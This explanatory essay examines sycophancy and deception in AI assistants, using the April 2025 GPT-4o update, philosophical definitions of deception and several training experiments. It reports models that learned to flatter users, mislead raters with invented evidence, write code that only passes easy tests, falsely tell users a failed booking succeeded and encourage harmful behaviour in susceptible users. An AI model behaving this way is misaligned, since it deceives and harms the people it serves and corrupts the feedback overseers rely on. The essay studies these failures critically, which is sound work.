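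An example with invented figures shows that the argument doesn't depend on readers being vain or lazy. Suppose a user thinks that half of all assistants are excellent and always right, and that the other half are ordinary and right 90% of the time. The user also thinks a certain home remedy is 80% likely to work. An ordinary assistant investigates and finds evidence that the remedy doesn't work. If its only goal is to seem excellent, should it tell the user?

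1. The user expects an excellent assistant to say "it works" 80% of the time, and an honest ordinary one to say so $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$ of the time.
2. By Bayes' rule, "it works" raises the user's belief that the assistant is excellent from 50% to $0.80/(0.80+0.74) = 52\%$. "It doesn't work" lowers it to $0.20/(0.20+0.26) = 43\%$. Without any later check, the pleasing answer is therefore worth 8.5 percentage points of reputation.
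3. If the user later learns the truth, a wrong answer reduces the belief to zero, and a correct one raises it to $1/(1+0.9) = 53\%$. Given the evidence and the user's starting belief, there is a 69% chance that the remedy doesn't work. The honest answer then leaves an expected reputation of 36%, and the pleasing one 16%.

If $m$ is the share of users who learn the truth, honesty is the better policy when

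$$20.2\,m > 8.5\,(1-m),$$

which means when $m$ is above about 30%. Below that, a user who wants nothing but the truth still rewards an assistant for agreeing. Surprising news really is more likely to come from a source that makes mistakes.

By this reasoning, competition should keep weather forecasts and sports results accurate, because everyone learns within a day or so whether they were right. It should help much less where users rarely discover errors, as with many medical and legal questions. El and Zou's simulated audience never learned whether a claim was true, so their experiment tests competition under conditions where Gentzkow and Shapiro would expect it to fail.

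Their model also predicts that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias, because one outlet's report may expose another's mistake. Newspapers can check each other this way because they print the same story for everyone, but an assistant gives its answer to one person, and no competitor sees it. Users can ask a second assistant, and audits like the one by the EBU and the BBC can expose errors that users miss, but an audit covers only a few thousand answers.

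A company could raise $m$ itself. Many assistants store old conversations, so a company that discovered a common error could notify everyone who had received the wrong answer, much as newspapers print corrections. Its users would then learn of mistakes they would otherwise have missed. The first company to do this might therefore look less accurate than rivals that didn't disclose their errors.

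## A documented case: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered people. On 2 May OpenAI published its own account of what happened. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the events for The New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. The two accounts agree on the main facts but differ on how clearly staff saw the problem before the launch.

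### How usage became a yardstick

ChatGPT began in late 2022 as a hastily built demonstration. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalls that this was controversial. OpenAI had previously judged its demonstrations by whether they impressed people, and some colleagues didn't see why it mattered if anyone used them. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

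### How one reward can dilute another

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. Its engineers often tested many small training changes separately and then combined them into one update. The April changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, among other things. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

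A weighted sum shows how this can happen. OpenAI hasn't published its rewards or their weights, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the total reward is

$$R = r_{\text{primary}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{thumbs}}.$$

If an honest answer scores 3 points higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 4 points lower on thumbs ratings, which have a weight of 0.3, its lead in total reward is $3 - 0.3 \times 4 = 1.8$ points. The primary signal has the same weight as before, but the thumbs ratings offset part of its effect.

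Suppose two other changes each reduce the honest answer's lead over the flattering one by another 1.2 points. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and training penalizes moving away from the starting model with weight $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the flattering answer with probability $\sigma(-\text{lead})$.

| Changes included | Honest answer's lead | Flattering answers |
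|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 5% |
| One | 1.8 | 14% |
| Two | 0.6 | 35% |
| All three | −0.6 | 65% |

Each change alone produces flattery in no more than 14% of answers, but combining them produces flattery in most answers.

Other causes may have contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams examined the update and blamed the heavy weight they had given to exchanges that users liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes an OpenAI model designer as saying that the update also launched with standing instructions that had unintended effects. OpenAI adds that ChatGPT's memory of a user can make sycophancy worse in some cases. The company called its explanation an early assessment, and nobody has published an estimate of how much each cause contributed.

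### The decision to launch

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on some users in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI says only that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The offline evaluations, in which a model answers fixed sets of test questions before release, also generally looked good.

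The people who tried the model by hand were less satisfied. OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy because some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal testing, but they give different impressions of what the company knew.

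OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against favourable numbers. It released the update because users had responded well, and later described that decision as wrong.

OpenAI rolled out the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. Users soon complained about absurd praise. When one user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law lists worse examples, including a reply that endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

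The replacement was a version from late March called GG, which OpenAI described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back to an earlier, less flattering version because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

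### How well the case fits the argument

The difficulty of measuring accuracy explains only part of what went wrong. A sycophancy test was evidently feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was already working on its own. But OpenAI had not made such a test a condition of release.

OpenAI had some reason to expect user ratings to correlate with quality, because in its experience a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. However, it published no figures comparing these ratings with expert checks, so outsiders can't tell how strong the correlation was or on which subjects it held.

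The clearest evidence from this case is about selection, because users' approval influenced the update twice, first as a reward in training and then in the A/B test that helped select the final version. If users' ratings favour flattery, an A/B test of similar users' preferences can't provide an independent check, since errors that pleased users in training will tend to pass the test too.

There is much less evidence that selection made ChatGPT less accurate. HH violated OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models, by flattering users. But neither account gives an accuracy figure for HH, which was among the highest-scoring candidates on intelligence. Replies that users shared show that HH sometimes endorsed dangerous ideas, but they can't establish an error rate because people share the most striking answers. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for warmth increased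 factual errors, including in GPT-4o, which makes a loss of accuracy plausible. However, they used a different training method and didn't test HH.

Flattering users and agreeing with their factual errors may also be separate problems. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* describes a study, presented in October 2026, that found different patterns inside language models for flattery, agreeing to please and well-founded agreement. The researchers could strengthen or weaken each pattern without noticeably changing the other two. A model might therefore praise a question excessively and still answer it correctly, or abandon a correct answer without flattering the user.

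Neither account reports that anyone at OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to mislead its users. However, someone did decide to release HH despite the testers' doubts, so the drift involved a conscious choice. In July 2025, Georgetown Law still listed as open questions who had authorised the release and what the company had known about the risk.

### Whether users solved the problem

An optimist could point out that users rejected HH almost at once. OpenAI began the rollback three days after completing the release, far sooner than most regulators or academic auditors could have acted. On this view, users soon complain when a company flatters them, and their public complaints make up for mistakes in testing.

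The complaints worked, but they came from outside the measures that OpenAI used to choose its models, which HH had passed. Neither account explains why people in the test liked a version that the most vocal users hated. Perhaps flattery is easier to recognise in public. In a private chat, praise for a business plan looks like a judgement of the plan, but someone who has seen ChatGPT praise the idea of a soggy cereal café knows that its praise means little. A wrong answer about a tenant's deposit wouldn't look ridiculous in a screenshot, so public complaints are a weaker safeguard against ordinary factual errors.

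Milder sycophancy lasted much longer. GPT-4o remained the default until August, more than three months after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. Some of the conversations started before the April update. The cases can't show how common such crises were, or what would have happened with a less agreeable assistant.

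*Cuando la IA te da siempre la razón*, in El País (Uruguay), describes how Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, asked ChatGPT about the number pi, which his eight-year-old son was studying. In May 2025, after the rollback, he spent three weeks convinced that he and the chatbot had made a mathematical discovery that threatened global security, and he contacted security agencies to warn them. Whenever he had doubts, ChatGPT gave him new arguments for the story. A measure of daily return visits would have counted his use during those weeks as a success. He began to see that the claims were false when he put them to Google's chatbot, Gemini.

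### What OpenAI changed

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with praise that users tire of, but not with false answers they never discover.

OpenAI announced more extensive changes on 2 May. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to acting on imperfect measures or testers' judgement even when A/B tests look good, which would have reversed the April decision. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

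Outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the company kept these promises. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes, arranged independent verification or disclosed the benchmarks it used to decide on releases.

OpenAI published figures in August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal. The card compares GPT-5's faster model with the latest version of GPT-4o.

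| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5, faster model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 |
| Short factual questions answered correctly, without web search | 44% | 46% |
| Short factual questions answered wrongly, without web search | 52% | 47% |

The sycophancy score fell by 64%, while the share of wrong answers fell by only about a tenth. Accuracy improved more on questions typical of ChatGPT with web search available. There, the share of claims that were false was 26% lower for GPT-5's faster model, and the share of answers with a major error was 44% lower. A language model graded these answers, and it agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims. Neither comparison can show how much of the improvement came from reducing sycophancy, since much else had changed between the two models.

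In early A/B tests with real users, sycophantic answers were also 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI didn't give the starting rate, so a 69% fall could mean a drop from 10% of answers to about 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%. Since the sycophancy score also served as a reward, the model may have learned to satisfy the grader rather than avoid sycophancy. OpenAI didn't say whether it used a different grader for these tests.

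### "Code Orange" and the end of GPT-4o

OpenAI had planned to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but some users found GPT-5 cold and missed the older model. Within days, Altman agreed to keep GPT-4o for paying users. In mid-October he said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users can now choose ChatGPT's personality.

That same month, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told all employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message to the reporters.

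The memo shows that user numbers were still an official goal six months after HH. It doesn't show that OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering to reach that goal, since more accurate or faster answers could also attract users. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" and called for a rapid effort to improve ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he asked staff to delay other projects, including advertising. He didn't specify which improvements should come first.

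OpenAI later scheduled GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026. By then, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it on a given day, or about 100,000 people according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This share probably understates GPT-4o's appeal, because OpenAI had promised to keep the model only for paying users. Some of the remaining users tried to recreate it on their own computers. OpenAI said it had taken their liking for GPT-4o's warmth into account when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

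### What laboratories now measure

By August 2026, OpenAI was testing its default models on several kinds of factual error. *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes one set of tests that uses conversations in which users had flagged a mistake, and another that uses difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The larger of the two new models made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor on both sets. The report has no separate section on sycophancy, so readers can't compare these models with GPT-5 on that measure.

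The same release shows how much discretion OpenAI still has over launches. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that broke its safety rules rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released the model anyway, because experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies, and said it would keep monitoring. The user data that outweighed the warning this time concerned harmful replies, whereas in the April 2025 decision on HH they concerned what people liked.

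Some of OpenAI's newer launch rules address other dangers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block even internal use of a model. The company introduced them along with other protections against harmful cyber actions, so a model that passes them may still not correct a user's mistake.

Other laboratories also test for sycophancy. Anthropic included an assessment in its report on Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes a method similar to GPT-5's, in which a language model rates the severity of an undesirable behaviour and training lowers the reward accordingly. The card classes both sycophancy and overconfidence as non-catastrophic harms. BNT News' *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, a Bulgarian version of an article from November 2026, reports that the newest Gemini model still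 missed the score that Google considers indicative of a well-balanced system. These companies use different tests, so their results can't be ranked.

Independent tests can lag behind the products. The same article describes a German study that put 192 questions to several chatbots. In each question, a person described their own manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour and asked whether it was all right. The chatbots objected in nine cases out of ten, but some agreed with the user in morally grey areas. The models were at least a year old when the article appeared, and each test was a single question and answer, unlike Brooks's three weeks of conversation.

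For information platforms, the most useful tests score agreement and truth separately. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) audited three generations of Gemini models this way. It rated 8,830 responses on five-point scales for sycophancy, truthfulness and how specific their refusals were, on the grounds that a pass-or-fail score hides milder forms of compliance.

Another approach is to test whether a model keeps a correct answer when a user objects. TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert* cites a report by UNESCO and University College London that found many models recall facts about climate change well but quickly abandon them when users push back. In the reporter's informal trial, ChatGPT praised his false objections as fair challenges but mostly kept to the scientific consensus.

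A developer could run this kind of test before every launch. The developer would ask the model questions with settled answers, object to each correct reply, and count how often the model abandoned its answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that rate from 5% to 7%, the developer would need about 2,200 correct replies from each version. A program could do most of the marking because the answers are already known.

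## Whether unintended misleading is deception

A developer may find that a new model abandons correct answers more often than the previous one and release it anyway. Some users will then believe false things, although nobody at the company wanted them to. A critic may call this deception, and the company may reply that it never meant to mislead anyone. The critic and the company may disagree about the facts, such as who knew what, but they may also mean different things by "deception".

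### Lying, deceiving and misleading

James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) compares the main definitions of both terms. On the traditional view, lying is telling someone something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. Deceiving is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that you know or believe to be false. A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but deceiving requires success. It doesn't require a false statement. A landlord who has never had a deposit case deceives his tenant if he says "I've never lost a deposit case" and the tenant concludes, as he intended, that he always wins. Philosophers call a true statement made to mislead a *palter*.

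Many philosophers use *mislead* to mean causing false beliefs, intentionally or not. In this sense, an outdated timetable misleads passengers, but the railway hasn't deceived them if it forgot to take the timetable down.

Other definitions require less. Under Thomas Carson's, a deceiver must intentionally cause a false belief that he doesn't hold himself, but he needn't think it is false. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, persuades Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Under Carson's definition he has deceived her, although he didn't think the bridge was unsafe. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan don't require intention either. They count anyone who causes a false belief, or merely allows one to continue, as deceiving. A teacher who passes on an honest mistake would then be deceiving the class.

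### Bullshit and functional deception

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described the bullshitter as neither honest nor a liar. A liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter wants to influence the audience and doesn't care whether what he says is true. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI. It also uses a later distinction between *hard* bullshit, which hides the speaker's aims, and *soft* bullshit, which is mere indifference to truth.

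Biologists need a definition that works for animals without intentions. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, discuss Brian Skyrms's influential account of such cases. On this account a signal deceives if it carries misinformation and systematically benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. The information that a signal $m$ carries about a state of the world $q$ is

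$$I(m,q) = \log_2 \frac{P(q \mid m)}{P(q)},$$

and a signal misinforms if it makes something false more probable.

Misinformation alone can't be enough for deception. Suppose it rains on 40% of all days, and on 70% of the days when the forecast is "rain likely". On the 30% of those days that stay dry, the forecast has raised the probability of rain from 40% to 70%, which is 0.81 bits of misinformation. The forecaster still hasn't deceived anyone, because forecasters use the phrase on account of the days when it is right.

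Artiga and Paternotte base their definition on this difference. The *function* of a trait is the effect that explains why the trait exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. Under their definition, a behaviour is deceptive if its function is to misinform and it succeeds. Capuchin monkeys sometimes deceive dominant monkeys by giving a false predator alarm that distracts them from food. A capuchin that gives the alarm because it mistook a branch for a predator causes the same false belief, but it has made an error and is not deceiving.

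Artiga and Paternotte don't require deception to benefit the sender, since people tell white lies that leave themselves worse off. On a platform, however, a benefit to the company is usually why an answer persists. A false answer is functionally deceptive if it persists because users who believe it rate it well or come back, which benefits the company.

### Four companies with the same false answer

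Suppose four companies run assistants that all tell tenants, in identical words, that a landlord may never keep part of a deposit for repainting. Tenants like the answer, but the law allows it if the tenant has damaged the walls.

- The *unaware* company believes that the answer is correct.
- The *warned* company has heard doubts from two employees who used to work in housing law, but hasn't checked.
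- The *informed* company had experts check its deposit answers and learned that 30% were wrong. It released the assistant anyway because more users came back.
- The *concealing* company got the same result, buried it and advertises its legal answers as reliable.

The table shows which of them deceive, or bullshit, on each account.

| Account | Unaware | Warned | Informed | Concealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
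| Traditional definition | No | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Carson's definition | No | If it vouches for answers it has no view on | Disputed | Yes |
| Chisholm and Feehan's definition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bullshit | Only if it doesn't care about truth | Likely, if it vouches for the answers | Likely | No, it tracks the truth to hide it |
| Functional account | Depends on why the answer survives | Same | Same | Same |

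The concealing company deceives its users about how reliable its assistant is, even if it regrets every wrong answer about deposits. The informed company is harder to judge. It foresees that some tenants will believe something false, but people don't intend everything they foresee. For example, a dentist knows that an injection will hurt but doesn't intend the pain.

One test is whether the company's plan would still work if nobody believed the false answers. If users came back because the new version was faster, their false beliefs would be a side effect. But if they came back because of the good news about their deposits, the company would have kept them through a false belief. If it understood this and went ahead, it could hardly call the result unintended.

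Under the functional account, the verdict is the same for all four companies because it doesn't depend on what anyone knew. If the assistants learned the answer from an outdated web page, none of them is deceptive. If training on ratings favoured the answer because tenants believed it, all four assistants are deceptive, including the one whose owners think the answer is correct. The traditional and functional definitions differ most in that last case.

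### When ignorance becomes negligence or wilful blindness

A company that doesn't deceive can still be to blame. *Negligence* means failing to take reasonable care, and the American judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test for it in 1947. A precaution is reasonable if its burden $B$ is smaller than the probability of harm $P$ multiplied by the size of the loss $L$:

$$B < P \times L.$$

Suppose an assistant answers a million questions about tenancy a year, and a possible fault would make 50,000 of the answers wrong, at an average cost to users of £20 each, so $L$ is £1 million. Having experts check 500 answers, at 15 minutes each and £80 an hour, costs £10,000 and would probably reveal the fault. If the company has no special reason for concern and the chance of the fault is 0.5%, the expected loss is £5,000, less than the cost of the check, so skipping it is reasonable. If two housing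 lawyers then give a warning that raises the chance to 10%, the expected loss rises to £100,000 and skipping the check is negligent. These figures are invented, and courts don't apply the test mechanically, but it shows why a warning matters even without proof of a fault. A vaguer warning, like that of the OpenAI testers who found the GPT-4o update slightly off, raises the probability by less.

*Wilful blindness* is worse than negligence, and the law often treats it as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind person must believe that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. Managers at the warned company are negligent if they neglect to do an audit, but wilfully blind if they think the answers are probably wrong and cancel the audit so that no report exists.

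If blame depended only on what a company knew, a company that checked and found it was misleading users would be blamed more than one that was warned it might be but never checked. Its lawyers might then advise it to stop measuring accuracy. Blaming companies for negligence and wilful blindness as well reduces this incentive, and so would requiring them to measure accuracy.

### What the company intends and what the model does

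A company and its model can also differ in honesty. A company may want accurate answers but train a model that asserts claims it internally estimates are unlikely to be true. A dishonest company can deceive people with a model that faithfully summarises a false document.

Judging a model separately requires a definition of deception that doesn't depend on consciousness. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition is easy to apply because it requires no view about what the system believes. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), starts from signalling theory and adds the condition that the outcome benefits the system.

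*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a stricter test that keeps intention and belief but computes both from a causal model of the situation. One system deceives another about a statement if four conditions hold:

1. The first system intends to influence the second one's decision.
2. The second system believes the statement.
3. The first system doesn't believe it.
4. The statement is false.

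Intention here is defined relative to a reference policy, an alternative way the system could have behaved. Belief and intention in this sense can be patterns in behaviour, which can be observed whether or not the system feels anything. Suppose a booking assistant receives an error message and tries again. The second attempt also fails, but the assistant tells the user that the flight is booked. Its second attempt is evidence that it registered the first failure. If it would have reported the failure when a thumbs-up from the user was guaranteed, that is evidence that it lied to get the thumbs-up.

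In one of the paper's two small test games, the best strategy was deceptive, and a system trained without safeguards learned it. A system trained with the check learned the best honest strategy in both games. A language model is much harder to test this way because nobody has a complete causal model of its conversations.

### Models that learned to persuade their raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval could make a model misleading, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote short programs. The team trained both models by reinforcement learning, then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge whether outputs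 were correct. The readers had three minutes per question and the students had ten. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after the training, and both earned more for correct judgements.

For the reading task, the team compared two reward models, one trained on general user preferences from the website Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of answers to this kind of question. For the programming task, the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

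| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, readers were wrong more often than chance. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so they hadn't become careless. The reading model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model learned to write code that was harder to read but still passed the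 tests people tended to write.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead in a control run, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem. The programming result is less surprising than the reading result because its reward openly favored programs that passed just two easy tests. People with more time or better tools might also have caught more errors.

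A method that had detected deliberately planted faults in another model did little better than chance here. That model had been trained to write bad code in response to a trigger, whereas nobody designed these models to make persuasive errors. A company shouldn't assume that a detector built for intentional sabotage will find misleading answers that arise from ordinary training.

### Models that singled out susceptible users

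Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama that had already gone through safety training. In each round, they trained the model on its highest- and lowest-rated conversations with these users.

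In the booking task, the assistant's booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see this. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip.

In another task, users described harmful desires, such as a wish to take drugs. Some would reward encouragement, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It targeted particular people, whereas the selective flattery in the earlier calculation targeted questions that users couldn't check. The model still targeted them when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility, so it could use other cues.

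When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Mixing in safety data didn't reliably help, even when it made up three quarters of the training examples. Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about success, but the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder to detect.

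All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to sometimes give bad behaviour good ratings. The experiment therefore shows what training on such ratings can do, but not how common they are. Paid raters offer some protection from targeting because a model usually has no information about who will rate it.

The models' written reasoning doesn't settle whether they intended to manipulate anyone. It usually justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, and sometimes openly described a plan to influence the user. Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply. Researchers don't need that reasoning to show that the claim about a booking was false and that the reward favoured it.

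### Measuring indifference to truth

Later work asked whether such a model is confused about the facts or has stopped reporting what it estimates to be true. Liang and colleagues measured this with a *Bullshit Index*. They asked a model multiple-choice questions and took the probability $p$ it gave to a statement as its internal belief. They recorded its explicit claim as $y=1$ if it told the user that the statement was true and $y=0$ if it said the statement was false. The index is

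$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p,y)|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim. Suppose four assistants all give the same four statements probabilities of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%.

| Assistant | Claims, in the same order | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | true, true, false, false | 0.01 |
| Lying | false, false, true, true | 0.01 |
| Indifferent | true, false, false, true | 1.00 |
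| Exaggerating | true, true, true, false | 0.35 |

The lying assistant scores as low as the sincere one because its claims depend just as strongly on its beliefs. This fits Frankfurt's distinction. The sign of $r$ shows which assistant is lying.

Liang and colleagues applied the index to versions of Llama trained for user satisfaction in the simulated shop from *RLHS*. Training raised the index by about 0.29. In a related test, the assistant helped shoppers who wanted a product with a certain feature, and the researchers controlled what information the assistant had.

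| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was present, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

More than 80% of the trained assistant's replies received the top satisfaction rating. Liang and colleagues interpret the results as a loss of commitment to the truth, because the assistant's internal estimates had changed much less than its claims. After training, the assistant also paltered (misled with true statements) more often, and each palter harmed shoppers' decisions nearly twice as much as before.

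"Indifference" may be slightly too strong a word. The trained assistant still claimed the feature 30 points more often when it was present than when it was missing. As the example of the exaggerating assistant shows, the index also rises when a model just becomes more likely to say yes. The result therefore doesn't show whether the assistant completely disregards the truth or is strongly biased towards good news, although a shopper who buys the wrong television is equally misled either way.

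The increases in bullshit were much smaller in scenarios outside the simulated shop, mostly between 4 and 10 points. An AI judge also classified the responses for these comparisons, and human judges agreed only slightly better than chance about what counted as bullshit. The figures for false claims about product features are stronger evidence, because the researchers knew which products had those features.

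### Whether the word stretches too far

If deception doesn't require intention, it may seem to cover every mistake. Chisholm and Feehan's definition has this problem. A textbook with a misprint would deceive its readers, and so would an assistant that gave last year's tax rates. The word would then not distinguish ordinary error from behaviour that needs a different response.

The functional account avoids this because it depends on why the false answers persist. If an assistant gives last year's tax rates because nobody has updated its sources, users' false beliefs don't explain the error, and updating the sources will fix it. The booking assistant claims success because users who believed the claim gave it good ratings. Updating its sources won't help, and if someone trains away one false claim, training on the same ratings may produce a subtler one, as happened in Williams and colleagues'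 experiment.

Some errors that result from selection are still not functionally deceptive. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to sound warm made them less accurate. If users reward warmth and the errors merely come with it, the errors are a by-product, as the heart's thumping is a by-product of pumping blood. They are functionally deceptive only if users' belief in them helps to earn the reward. Much of the drift in a company's updates may consist of such by-products, which can reduce accuracy just as much as deception does.

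A company could partly test the difference. It could show volunteers the pleasing answer about deposits and an honest one, and tell half of them the correct law before they choose. If uninformed volunteers choose the pleasing answer 60% of the time and informed volunteers choose it 30% of the time (invented figures), its advantage depends on a false belief. The company could then train another version with a reward for correctness, as Wen and colleagues did in their control run, to find out whether that advantage explains the assistant's behaviour. If the false answer becomes rare, the original reward was probably responsible.

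Such tests are easier to interpret for training than for A/B testing, because training can reward a particular false answer, while an A/B test selects a whole version that may contain thousands of changes. An outsider who sees one wrong answer usually can't tell which kind of error it is. The functional theory is also still disputed, and *Deception as Mimicry* defends a revised version against several objections.

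Another objection is that "deceive" normally expresses blame, and people don't blame fireflies. This is a good reason to call a model "functionally deceptive" and keep the traditional definition for people and companies. The unaware company can then have a functionally deceptive assistant without being a deceiver itself. But if it learns how the assistant gets its ratings and keeps training on them, it can no longer claim ignorance.
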